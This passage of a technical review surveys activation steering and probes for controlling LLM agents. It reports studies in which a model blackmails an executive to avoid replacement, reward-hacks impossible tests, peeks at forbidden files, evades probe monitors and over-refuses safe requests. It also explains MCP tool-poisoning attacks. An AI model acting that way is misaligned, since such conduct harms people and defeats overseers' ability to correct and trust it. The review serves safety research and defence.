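Several newer methods make a finer decision than whether to steer. Fereidouni and colleagues keep an existing gate, such as CAST or DSAS, and also choose which of the numbers in the activation to change. They first discard the numbers that don't reliably separate wanted from unwanted examples. With 700 examples of each, a number stays only if its AUC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. For each remaining number, they fit one bell curve to its values on unwanted examples and another to its values on wanted ones. At each token, they steer a number only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. If a number averages 3 on toxic text and 1 on harmless text, with equal spread, they steer it at 2.6 but not at 1.2.

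This leaves more of the activation untouched. Unsteered Gemma-3-4B wrote toxic continuations 6.52 per cent of the time. Under the same limit on lost capability, DSAS reduced this to 3.52 per cent, and adding the extra selection reduced it to 0.48 per cent. Fereidouni and colleagues found smaller gains in some other combinations. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, using CAST to steer away from a concept such as football left 67 per cent of the original mentions, and the extra selection lowered this to 61 per cent. All these tests used ordinary text, so they don't show whether the method preserves the format of tool calls.

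Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train a gate that sets the steering strength from the current activation, much as Heyman and Vandeputte did. They extend this to several vectors at once, for instance one for answering in German and one for being formal, each with its own gate. Averaged over nine models and 126 language-behaviour pairs, constant vectors scored 49.6 out of 100, a written prompt 72.4 and jointly trained gates 82.5. The gates also did less damage to general knowledge. On two Llama models, accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 70.7 per cent without steering to 63.9 with two gated vectors and to 41.6 with two constant ones.

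Liu's medical experiments also hint that adapting the change can matter. A small trained network that computed a different change for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the full test of 1,273 questions, where the fixed vectors had failed. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong.

### Keeping agents in their roles

The strongest result on complete tasks comes from teams of agents. ChatDev and MetaGPT write software using separate agents for roles such as programmer and reviewer. Sometimes an agent does another's job, as when a reviewer edits the code instead of commenting on it. Yang and colleagues built a steering vector for each role by running the model on the same task with and without the role's instructions and averaging the difference in activations. They also trained a probe for each role to detect when an agent oversteps it. At every token, their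 method adds the role's vector in proportion to the probe's score.

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which at least one agent overstepped its role.

| Method | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 42.67 | 25.33 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92 | 18.75 |
| A second model checks each reply and orders a retry | 15.25 | 15.33 |
| LoRA | 11.50 | 19.33 |
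| Role steering with a probe | 7.75 | 7.83 |

Steering also raised the quality score of the finished software by 10 to 11 per cent compared with role instructions alone. The steered teams finished tasks 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast and used 27 to 39 per cent fewer tokens, since agents no longer duplicated each other's work. Yang and colleagues built the vectors and probes from a different collection of software tasks, so the method transferred to new tasks. But the comparison doesn't include the same vectors at constant strength, so it's unclear how much the probe contributed.

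### Conditions for a useful gate

Letting a probe decide when to steer helps only if the model can already produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tried ASA on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a probe again separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9994. The model made no tool calls before or after steering, and they conclude that steering can't create a missing ability. A developer can check for the ability by sampling the unsteered model on requests that clearly need a tool. The check should use the full system prompt, because even the 1.5-billion-parameter model made no calls without it.

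It also helps if the model makes the decision at a known token. Gong and colleagues showed that whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool depends on its first token, so the software can read and steer at that token. Refusal works in a similar way. When Liu used the code from the medical experiments to steer refusals, the model refused 9 of 50 borderline requests, up from 4. The medical errors did not arise at a single known token. A probe at the end of the prompt detected overthinking with only 54.4 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, so the failure mostly developed during the reasoning. Steering only the first half of the answer lowered the score by 11 points, and steering only the second half lowered it by 7.

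For an agent, this makes a probe more useful for decisions at the start of a step, such as whether to call a tool, than for plans that go wrong gradually. Role steering is a partial exception, because an agent may overstep at any point in a long reply. Knowing the possible locations isn't enough by itself. Vitenko steered at paragraph breaks, which software could easily find, but the probe couldn't identify the right ones often enough.

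The probe should also be trained on activations like those it will read in use, because steering changes them. Vitenko's probe, trained on unsteered text, fired at 12 per cent of breaks during steering instead of the intended 10. With two vectors the mismatch can be larger, because each gate reads activations that the other vector has already changed. When Gurgurov and colleagues combined gates they had trained separately, the average score was 64.8. Training the second gate with the first one active raised it to 78.3, and training both together gave the 82.5.

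Yang and colleagues' method seems to break this rule, since they trained their probes on the last tokens of finished attempts and then used them at every token, as Liu did. The results may differ because the vectors do. A role vector reinforces an instruction already in the prompt, so applying it at the wrong moment may do little harm, whereas Liu's vector spoiled 63 correct answers out of 180 when applied constantly. If that explanation is right, a gate needs to be most accurate where the vector does the most damage.

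ASA has the same problem in a full agent loop. Its tests used single requests, but an agent would run the gate before every step, after earlier tool results and steered decisions had changed the context. The developer would probably need to run the agent with steering on, label the new steps and refit the probe, perhaps more than once. That requires rollouts and labels, which steering was supposed to avoid.

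## Can steering and probes meet safety goals?

A safety goal is harder to meet than a target rate of tool calls because the agent has to avoid harmful actions, even when an attacker tries to provoke them, while remaining useful. It also shouldn't replace one kind of misconduct with another, which a test of a single behaviour can easily miss.

### Ignoring malicious tool descriptions

Many agents get their tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Each server supplies descriptions of its tools, which the agent's software puts in the model's context next to the user's request. In an attack called tool poisoning, an attacker who controls a server writes instructions into a description, such as an order to send the user's private files elsewhere. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) demonstrates that the description can lead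 the agent to misuse harmless tools, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool.

*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested steering as a defence on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on, using attacks from *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark based on real MCP servers. The researchers tried a difference of averages, a vector built from sparse autoencoder features, and a small network that computes a different change for each input (hypernet steering).

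The fixed vectors could substantially change how well the model resisted attacks. The researchers read the outputs and found that the improvement did not come simply from more refusals. The difference-of-averages vector often made the attack less salient to the model, and the sparse autoencoder vector often broke loops in which the model's reasoning kept reinforcing itself.

An agent can resist every attack by refusing to do anything. Suppose an agent follows the attacker's instructions on 60 of 100 poisoned tasks. One steering vector might make it refuse all 100, so no attack succeeds but no user gets any help. Another might let 20 attacks succeed while the agent completes the user's task in the other 80 cases. A score that counts only successful attacks would rank the first vector higher, even though it makes the agent useless.

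Hypernet steering could give a stronger defence, but it was very sensitive to the outputs the researchers trained it to produce, and it was easy to steer too hard. They describe their results as early and recommend also testing any such defence on harmless tasks. *MCPTox*'s attacks are also a limited test, because people designed the patterns behind them and nobody optimised them against a particular defence. An attacker who could test descriptions against the steered model might find some that still work.

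Developers can also defend an agent without access to its activations. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that scanning tool descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected fewer than half of its attack scenarios. It also recommends storing a fingerprint of each description when the agent first registers the tool, so software can warn the user if the description later changes. Tool-Guard, the defence in *Think Twice Before You Act*, divides the tools into two groups and plans with each group separately, so a poisoned description can't influence how the agent uses tools in the other group. It then checks each chosen call before running it. Tool-Guard uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, whereas a fixed steering vector adds almost no computation. But the tests of Tool-Guard used other benchmarks, so the results don't show which defence stops more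 attacks.

*CounterSteer* (2026) applies steering to a related attack, indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions arrive in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

### Reducing unwanted traits

Some safety problems, such as deception or sycophancy, can appear in almost any task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent traits like these. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated procedure can build a persona vector from only a written description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on replies that show the trait and on replies that don't. A developer can use it to suppress or monitor the trait, and the book suggests using such vectors to correct unwanted changes in character after fine-tuning.

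Building a persona vector from a written description is convenient, but the vectors Kocielnik and colleagues built this way changed what models reported about themselves and not how they played. A developer who uses a persona vector to make an agent more honest should therefore test the agent's behaviour, for instance by checking whether it reports a failed tool call.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, extended the same idea to many more concepts. The journal *Science* published the work in 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. Their method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept and works as follows:

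1. At each layer, train a nonlinear predictor f to recognise the concept from the activation h.
2. Compute the gradient of f for each training example, which gives the direction in which a small change in h would change the prediction fastest.
3. Average the products of these gradients with themselves: M = mean(∇f ∇fᵀ).
4. Take the main direction of M (its top eigenvector) as the concept vector for that layer.
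5. Add a multiple of each layer's vector at every token to steer, or combine the readings from all layers to detect the concept.

Suppose the gradients on two examples are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The diagonal entries of M are then 4 and 1, and its other entries are zero, so the main direction is (1, 0). The predictor depends most on the first input coordinate, and the second coordinate's opposite effects in the two examples don't change that.

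The researchers steered models towards concepts as varied as programming languages, poetic English and dishonesty, sometimes combining several at once. They report that earlier methods couldn't steer models towards some of these concepts. Their detectors also beat earlier activation-reading methods on seven benchmarks covering false statements, toxicity and harmful content. The table shows results for detecting made-up content with Llama-3.1-8B. For the general test, the researchers reused directions learned from question answering.

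| Detector | Accuracy on question answering, per cent | F1 on the general test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 0.24 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 0.62 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 0.71 |
| Nonlinear method, all layers | 93.8 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement on the general test came from combining layers. The nonlinear method's F1 was only 0.01 higher than the linear method's, so a developer could start with simple probes at several layers. The paper reports that its detectors outperform GPT-4o, but the accuracy and F1 it lists for GPT-4o are the same on both of these tests, which looks like a copying error.

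Steering many concepts in single replies doesn't show that an agent will stay honest through a long task. UC San Diego, where some of the researchers work, says the next steps include adapting the steering to specific inputs.

### Steering during training to prevent a trait

A developer can also use a trait vector to stop a model from acquiring the trait during fine-tuning. This method, called preventative steering, adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data would raise a model's sycophancy from 0 to 3 on some scale. If steering already supplies those 3 units, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and sycophancy should stay near 0 after the vector is removed.

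*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) compares preventative steering with other ways to stop sycophancy. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B with DPO on a dataset that makes the model more sycophantic, even though very few of its examples look sycophantic. They measured sycophancy by asking the model factual questions, telling it that its answers were wrong, and counting how often it changed them.

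Filtering the data didn't solve the problem. A language model flagged less than 1 per cent of the examples as sycophantic, and the flagged answer was more often the worse one of its pair. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe scored highest reduced the behaviour only slightly. The likely cause is that the dataset pairs answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one. The larger model is far more sycophantic, so training towards its answers may pass on the trait even when no single answer shows it.

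What worked best was an extra penalty during training:

penalty = λ · [ (∇s · v)(h · v) ]²

Here, s is how strongly the model prefers the better answer, v is the sycophancy direction, h is the activation, and λ is the penalty's weight. The term ∇s · v measures how much the preference would change if the activation moved along v, and h · v measures how far the activation already points that way. If these are 0.5 and 2, the sycophancy direction contributes roughly their product, 1, to the preference. The penalty pushes that contribution towards zero.

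With this penalty, the model kept nearly all the benchmark gains from DPO while its sycophancy stayed close to its pre-DPO level. Preventative steering with the same vector also helped, though less. The other methods, including data filtering and penalising individual answers, were no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

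The method needs some trial and error, because several similar penalties failed on the same task. The sycophancy measure is incomplete. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even if the user was right to object. A developer should also test whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

### Finding out what drives misconduct

Steering can also help explain bad behaviour. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers derived vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then ran the stories back through it and recorded the activations.

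In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

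Steering with the same "desperate" vector increased reward hacking in coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, and steering with "calm" reduced it. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It noticed that all the test inputs shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such inputs. Activation along the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

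When the researchers added the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated more while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A monitor that checked the text for signs of panic would miss these cases, so Anthropic proposes tracking the vectors as an early warning. It also warns that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to hide the underlying state instead of removing it.

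The experiments show that the vectors influence behaviour, but not that the "desperate" vector represents desperation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't separate emotions from the situations in which people feel them. A story about a desperate character usually also contains a deadline or a lack of options, and the vector may represent those. This matters little in practice if the developer only wants to lower the rate of blackmail in the same test, but it matters more if they assume that adding the "calm" vector will help wherever a person would feel desperate.

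Steering with other emotions had side effects that would be easy to overlook. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail. With strong steering, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage but still harmed the executive. A test that counted only blackmail could have recorded this as an improvement. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so a developer trying to make an agent more confident could accidentally make it more dangerous.

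### Testing a model that recognises the test

Blackmail scenarios are contrived, and a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. A developer can check for this by building a steering vector from the difference in activations between prompts that look like tests and similar prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtracting it during the safety test. If, for example, a model blackmails someone in 2 per cent of normal runs and 15 per cent of steered ones, its good behaviour in the normal runs may have depended on recognising the test.

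However, the increase in blackmail might instead occur because the vector reduces caution in general, as lowering "nervous" apparently did. The usual comparison with random vectors helps check for this, and a comparison with vectors for unrelated concepts is stricter. If blackmail doesn't increase, the result is also inconclusive, because steering may have failed to remove the model's recognition of the test.

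Steering suits this purpose because the developer uses it only in testing, so any slight drop in the model's performance doesn't affect users. The model must still understand the scenario well enough to make a real choice.

### Limiting reward hacking after training

If a deployed agent still games its tests, the developer can steer against that too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses activation capping, which limits how far an activation can point in the direction associated with reward hacking:

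h' = h − max(0, h · v̂ − τ) v̂

With a cap τ of 2, an activation's component along v̂ drops to 2 if it was 5, and stays the same if it was 1. The cap leaves most activations unchanged. The researchers report that capping reduces reward hacking, and that directions taken from coding agents also work on tasks in ordinary language. They did not test models trained to deceive or to evade probes, and leave this to future work.

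### Using a probe's score as part of the reward

A developer who plans to use RL anyway can try to prevent the model from learning to cheat. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probe scores as rewards to train a model to make fewer false statements. Fel and colleagues tested a similar approach to keep an agent from cheating.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The agent reads the numbers from one file and submits arithmetic expressions. The prompt gives a range that contains the target, and a second file contains the target itself, but the instructions forbid the agent to open it. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so the agent can learn to solve the puzzles without cheating. If it solves one on attempt n, it earns

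r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and otherwise it earns nothing. This reward favours peeking, because an agent that knows the target can get full marks on its first attempt.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty based on a reading of activations at layer 19. They took the direction either from a probe trained on forbidden and permitted tool calls or from a difference of averages between honest and cheating solutions to programming tasks. Each rollout's score is its highest reading at any token, measured in standard deviations from the average of its group of 32:

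r' = r − 0.4 · score

For example, a rollout that peeks and solves the puzzle on the first attempt earns a reward of 1.0. If its score is one standard deviation above average, the penalty lowers that reward to 0.6. An honest rollout that needs two attempts earns 0.9, which rises to 1.3 if its score is one standard deviation below average. GRPO then makes the honest solution more likely.

The weight of 0.4 shrinks as the rewards in a group become more alike and reaches zero when they are equal, so the penalty disappears if every rollout in a group peeks and solves the puzzle at once. The penalty therefore has to take effect before every rollout cheats.

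The researchers also tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, with a forbidden file that contained the best move. They hadn't trained the models on chess. The figures are percentages, and the results after training are averages over three runs.

| Training on Countdown | Peeks, Countdown | Honest solutions, Countdown | Peeks, chess | Honest solutions, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15 | not given | 30 | 26 |
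| Ordinary GRPO | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Penalty, using the trained model's own activations | near 0 | 96–98 | at most 0.4 | 48–60 |
| Penalty, using a separate frozen model | near 0 | 96–98 | at most 0.4 | 71 |

With ordinary GRPO, the model was cheating every time within ten updates. The same happened when the penalty used a random direction instead of the real one, so the penalty works because of the direction it uses. Discarding the rollouts in which the model peeked worked in only one of three runs.

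The improvement on chess suggests that the model learned something broader than avoiding one file. Both tasks are small, though, and involve an obvious forbidden file. Reward hacks in real software can be much harder to define. Countdown also has a simple honest strategy, which may have made cheating easier to suppress. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that reward hacking can return after a model retreats from it, and that this depends strongly on how scarce legitimate rewards are during the retreat. It also adds a penalty to GRPO for activations linked to shortcuts, and reports that this suppresses hacking more robustly than steering the model as it generates text.

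These methods supplement RL, so the developer still pays for the rollouts and the environment. Scoring the rollouts with a frozen model adds a forward pass over each one. For Countdown, the paper names the larger Qwen3.6-35B as this frozen model, but elsewhere it describes the scorer as the frozen base model. With these methods, a run that would have taught the model to cheat may produce a useful agent instead.

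### Training a model not to give harmful answers

Fel and colleagues also computed the whole reward from activations. They trained two chat models on harmful requests: Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that no longer refused them. The reward was higher when activations pointed away from a harmfulness direction, and a second term kept the model close to a teacher model's behaviour. The table shows the Mistral results, with harm scored from 0 to 1. All the figures come from single runs.

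| Method | Harm score | Safe requests answered, per cent | New safe requests answered, per cent | AUC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.70 | 98 | 91 | 0.87 |
| DPO on less harmful answers | 0.25 | 92 | 91 | 0.86 |
| Penalty that directly changes the activations | 0.16 | 98 | 91 | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy of the model | 0.01 | 80 | 67 | 0.84 |

The frozen-copy reward nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model also refused many more safe requests. The paper's phrase "a few more refusals" understates this change. Refusals rose from 9 to 33 per cent on safe requests that the researchers hadn't used to select the model. The increase was smaller for the Llama model, from 11 to 19 per cent.

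An agent that refuses a third of safe requests would be frustrating to use, so a developer might reasonably prefer DPO despite its higher harm score. But when the researchers began the model's reply with compliant words, DPO's harm score was 0.55, compared with 0.04 for the frozen-copy reward.

Another problem was reward hacking against the probe. Models trained for too long produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well because they contained nothing harmful.

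### Does training against a probe ruin it as a monitor?

The main objection to these methods is that a model trained against a probe may learn to avoid triggering it without changing the behaviour. The developer would then believe the misconduct had stopped, and would have lost a way of detecting it. In the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one participant expected a model to learn this quickly, and thought RL might also spoil probes that weren't used in training.

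How the probe's score enters training makes a large difference. If s(τ) is the score of a rollout τ and π(τ) is the rollout's probability, the gradient of the average score is

E[ s(τ) ∇ log π(τ) ] + E[ ∇s(τ) ]

The ∇ log π(τ) term reduces the score by making high-scoring rollouts less likely. The ∇s(τ) term reduces it by changing the activations directly, so the model can write the same cheating solution and get a lower score. A developer can drop the ∇s(τ) term by treating the score as a fixed number, as ordinary RL does with rewards.

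In the Countdown experiment, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted calls) fell from 98 to 57 per cent when training included the direct change. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When training left out the direct change, the original probe's accuracy was 87 to 90 per cent. A newly trained linear probe reached 97 to 98 per cent in every case. The harmlessness experiments showed the same pattern. After 400 updates with the direct change, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones, but a new probe still reached at least 0.83.

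Even the probes that still worked after training were about 88 per cent accurate. At that accuracy, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones when harmful calls are rare, so the probes would need a new threshold or further training before deployment.

These tests leave part of the objection unanswered, because they used fixed text. The researchers had the trained models read old rollouts and existing answers, then checked whether probes could still classify them. This shows whether the model still represents the difference between good and bad text, but not whether it will find new ways to cheat that the probe misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a form of evasion that doesn't depend on the direct change. In early experiments, responses grew longer during RL, and this was enough to evade simple probes that averaged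 over tokens or read only the last one. The team switched to an attention probe, which was less sensitive to length.

Retraining the probe during the run may help or make matters worse. A commenter in the same online discussion worried more about repeatedly retrained probes than fixed ones, since the model might learn representations that no probe can read easily. If the probe stays fixed, the developer can probably train another one afterwards. Fel and colleagues found some support for this worry in a small artificial network, from which they repeatedly removed the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When they found and removed it at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction that a linear probe could read. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the feature moved into a nonlinear pattern that a small neural network could read almost perfectly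 but a linear probe could barely detect.

They didn't see this in the language models. Retraining the harmfulness probe after every update didn't hide harmfulness from a new linear probe, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better.

Fel and colleagues accept that models can evade a probe, but disagree that developers should therefore avoid such training. They argue that evasion takes recognisable forms, each of which developers can look for with a suitable probe. They also point out that ordinary training creates similar pressure whenever developers adjust the reward after seeing a model cheat. They acknowledge that it remains unknown whether their mostly favourable results would hold in much larger models and longer training runs.

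Their answer is convincing when the developer has labelled examples of the behaviour, because the developer can then train a new probe and compare it with the old one. It helps less with misconduct that nobody has labelled. A sensible precaution is to keep some probes and test cases out of training, so that at least one monitor has not influenced the reward.

### Changing the weights or steering at run time

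Safety training changes the model's weights, so the model behaves the same way wherever it runs, and the serving software doesn't need to read or modify activations. But if the training makes the agent refuse too much, the developer has to retrain it or return to an earlier version, then repeat the tests.

A steering vector is easy to revise because the developer can halve its strength or remove it without another training run. This could make it useful as a temporary fix for a newly discovered problem. However, it works only while the software applies it correctly, and a developer who releases a model's weights can't make other people use the vector.

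Developers also need to test each revision for more than its intended effect, because steering for one trait can weaken safeguards elsewhere. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, and Yap's vector for independence made an agent ask its user far fewer questions. Before using a vector that reduces needless refusals, for example, a developer should check whether the agent still refuses harmful requests and asks before it deletes a file.

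Someone with an open-weight agent can also use steering to remove its refusals. Steering can reduce accidental harm by such an agent, but it can't protect against the person who controls the software.

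## Which method does best on the same task, and at what total cost?

Many results so far compare a method with an unchanged model, or with other methods that learned from different data. A fair ranking needs the same model, task and test for every method. It should also include ongoing costs, such as retesting the agent whenever the model changes.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on AxBench

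The 2025 benchmark AxBench measures how well a method makes a model include a given concept in its replies. Heyman and Vandeputte used two of its subsets, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts each. Each concept has 72 training examples, with replies written by a frontier model. A language model rates each test reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the question. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

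The first six rows below come from AxBench's original paper, and the others from later work.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| SFT | 0.714 | not given |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained vector, one layer (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
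| LoRA with a newer training objective | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| HyperSteer, a network that computes a change for each prompt | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Constant vectors that imitate prompting, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Learned strengths that imitate prompting, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting did best in the original results. It scored about four times as high as steering with a difference of averages on the smaller model and over three times as high on the larger one. LoRA also beat the difference of averages on both models, but the trained steering vector scored slightly higher than LoRA on Gemma-2-9B.

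Later methods have caught up with prompting. At every layer, Heyman and Vandeputte's best version learns a direction and how strongly to apply it to each token. It beat prompting by 0.14 points on the smaller model and 0.045 on the larger one, on a two-point scale. Its replies contained more of the concept, but on the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the question. The prompting scores come from the earlier paper, so the 0.045 lead may not mean much.

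The learned version also loses part of steering's cost advantage, because it needs a training run for every concept and a prompt that already works, which a developer could simply use instead. In the same researchers' tests of personality traits, it scored only slightly higher than prompting on two Llama models at equal coherence (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7), but much higher on Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6).

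Steering may be more useful as an addition to a prompt. The table shows how often four models followed formatting instructions, in per cent.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and a constant vector, one layer | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
| Instruction and a learned strength, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

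The constant vector alone had almost no effect in three of these models, yet adding it to the written instruction raised the score by 6 to 16 points. With the learned strength, coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100. The two methods also suit different instructions, because five of the 12 types in this test include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a sentence can express but a single vector can't.

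These tests measured the style and content of replies and involved no tools, so the ranking may differ for decisions such as whether to search the web.

### What a two-minute vector can replace

Cui and Chen compared steering with fine-tuning and with examples in the prompt. Their most successful steering vectors come from the model's own mistakes on a set of training questions. For example, if the model answers "London" when asked for the capital of France, the software pairs that question with "Paris" in one set and with "London" in the other. It then takes the difference between the two sets' average activations and searches for the best layer and strength. On a benchmark of 4,000 questions, the whole process took 103 seconds on average.

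The vector for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up less than 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a LoRA trained on a compressed model. A developer could store 1,000 vectors in 10 megabytes and switch between them.

Cui and Chen write that RL takes "hours, if not days", but they didn't run it. The time difference is plausible, since the small agent runs described earlier took about 10 to 290 GPU-hours. But without RL scores on their 15 tests of bias, morality and alignment, the study can't show that steering gives the same result for less money.

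The paper compares steering with SFT only on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. It uses Vicuna-7B and a publicly available version that other people had fine-tuned on the same test, which raised accuracy by 9 points. The best steering vector, applied to the original model, beat the fine-tuned version by 22 points. The paper's introduction gives the 22 points as the gain over the original model, which doesn't match the appendix. The single public model is a weak baseline, because nobody tuned its training for this comparison.

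Examples in the prompt sometimes beat steering. Cui and Chen gave each model ten example questions that it had previously answered wrongly. With Nous-Hermes-2, the examples did better than a steering vector built from the model's mistakes on 12 of the 13 bias and morality tests. With a distilled DeepSeek model, the vector did better on nine of the 13 and worse on one. Adding steering to the examples improved results by about 3 points on bias and 16 to 18 on alignment. But the examples lengthen every request, so a developer who makes millions of calls might accept a slightly worse result from the vector.

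The automatic search can also pick a harmful setting. It chose strengths of up to 32 for reducing sycophancy, and the resulting vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 21 points. The truthfulness vectors lowered it by 13 points. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points. A search that uses only the target score will therefore miss some of these losses.

Cui and Chen also suggest that steering helps less with knowledge and reasoning because it changes so little of the model. Adding a fixed vector at one layer is mathematically the same as changing one bias vector (a list of constants that a layer adds to its output), while training can change billions of weights.

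### An agent that asks needless questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of these methods on an agent's decisions. It tests a prompt, gated steering and two kinds of LoRA on agents that ask questions the context already answers. For example, a user tells an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, although the workspace contains only one addressed to Sam.

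In this toy environment, the agent sees a one-line task and three items, and must reply with one line that either acts on an item or asks a question. The scenarios come in pairs with identical instructions. In one scenario, only one item fits the request, while in the other the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask. An agent that never asks therefore can't do well.

Only five of the 13 model families considered were suitable. The behaviour probe needs examples of a model asking a question on some clear requests and acting straight away on others. Three families always asked, two almost never did, and another three couldn't keep to the reply format. Of the remaining five, Phi-4 asked a needless question on 36 per cent of clear requests and the other four on 84 to 90 per cent.

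The gate uses two probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. One predicts whether the model is about to ask a question, and the other predicts whether the request is ambiguous. The software steers the model only if the first probe predicts a question and the second predicts that the request is clear. It sets the activation's component along a chosen direction to a fixed value, then makes no further changes while the model writes its reply.

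Before testing the complete system, the researchers checked whether the behaviour probe's direction could change the model's decision to ask or act. Setting the component along that direction to its average over episodes where the model acted turned only 12 to 20 per cent of needless questions into actions in four of the model families, and 75 per cent in Phi-4. Moving it further, by the difference between the averages for acting and asking, raised this to 72 to 100 per cent. With this stronger setting, 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies acted on the correct item.

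Random directions had almost no effect, but Zavattari and colleagues tested them only at the weaker setting. The two groups have nearly the same average along a random direction, so that test hardly moves the activation. An equally large push in another direction might still stop the questions. The high share of correct actions makes it unlikely that the questions stopped merely because the agent was disrupted.

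In four families, the ambiguity probe usually classified the request as clear even when the model asked a question. Moving that probe's component further towards "clear" removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen2.5-3B and none of 76 in Gemma-2-2B. Teaching these models to recognise ambiguity would probably not help much, since they already do. In Phi-4, however, needless questions tended to come when the model's activations showed more uncertainty about the request.

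### Steering, a prompt and two LoRAs on Qwen2.5-3B

In three runs of 200 episodes each, Qwen2.5-3B failed in 91, 86 and 95 episodes without a fix, and in 24, 17 and 16 with gated steering. An independent person judged a sample of 60 episodes without knowing which were steered, and found an 81 per cent reduction in interventions. This was close to the 87 per cent that the automatic rule gave for the same sample.

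The study compares all the methods by a measure called burden. A simulated overseer watches some of the episodes, and watches more of them after it sees a failure. With N episodes, of which the overseer watches W and intervenes in I,

B = (W + 2I) / N

Each method went through three runs:

| Method | Reduction in burden, per cent | Legitimate questions lost, of roughly 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to ask unnecessary questions | −20, −1, −11 | not given |
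| Gated steering | 73, 91, 87 | 2 to 4 |
| LoRA on eight selected layers | 84, 85, 86 | at most 10 |
| LoRA on all layers | 86, 78, 82 | 14, 11, 12 |

The instruction made matters worse, raising interventions from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82. But the researchers tried only one instruction, on a model with 3 billion parameters. Different wording, or a few examples of when to ask, might have worked.

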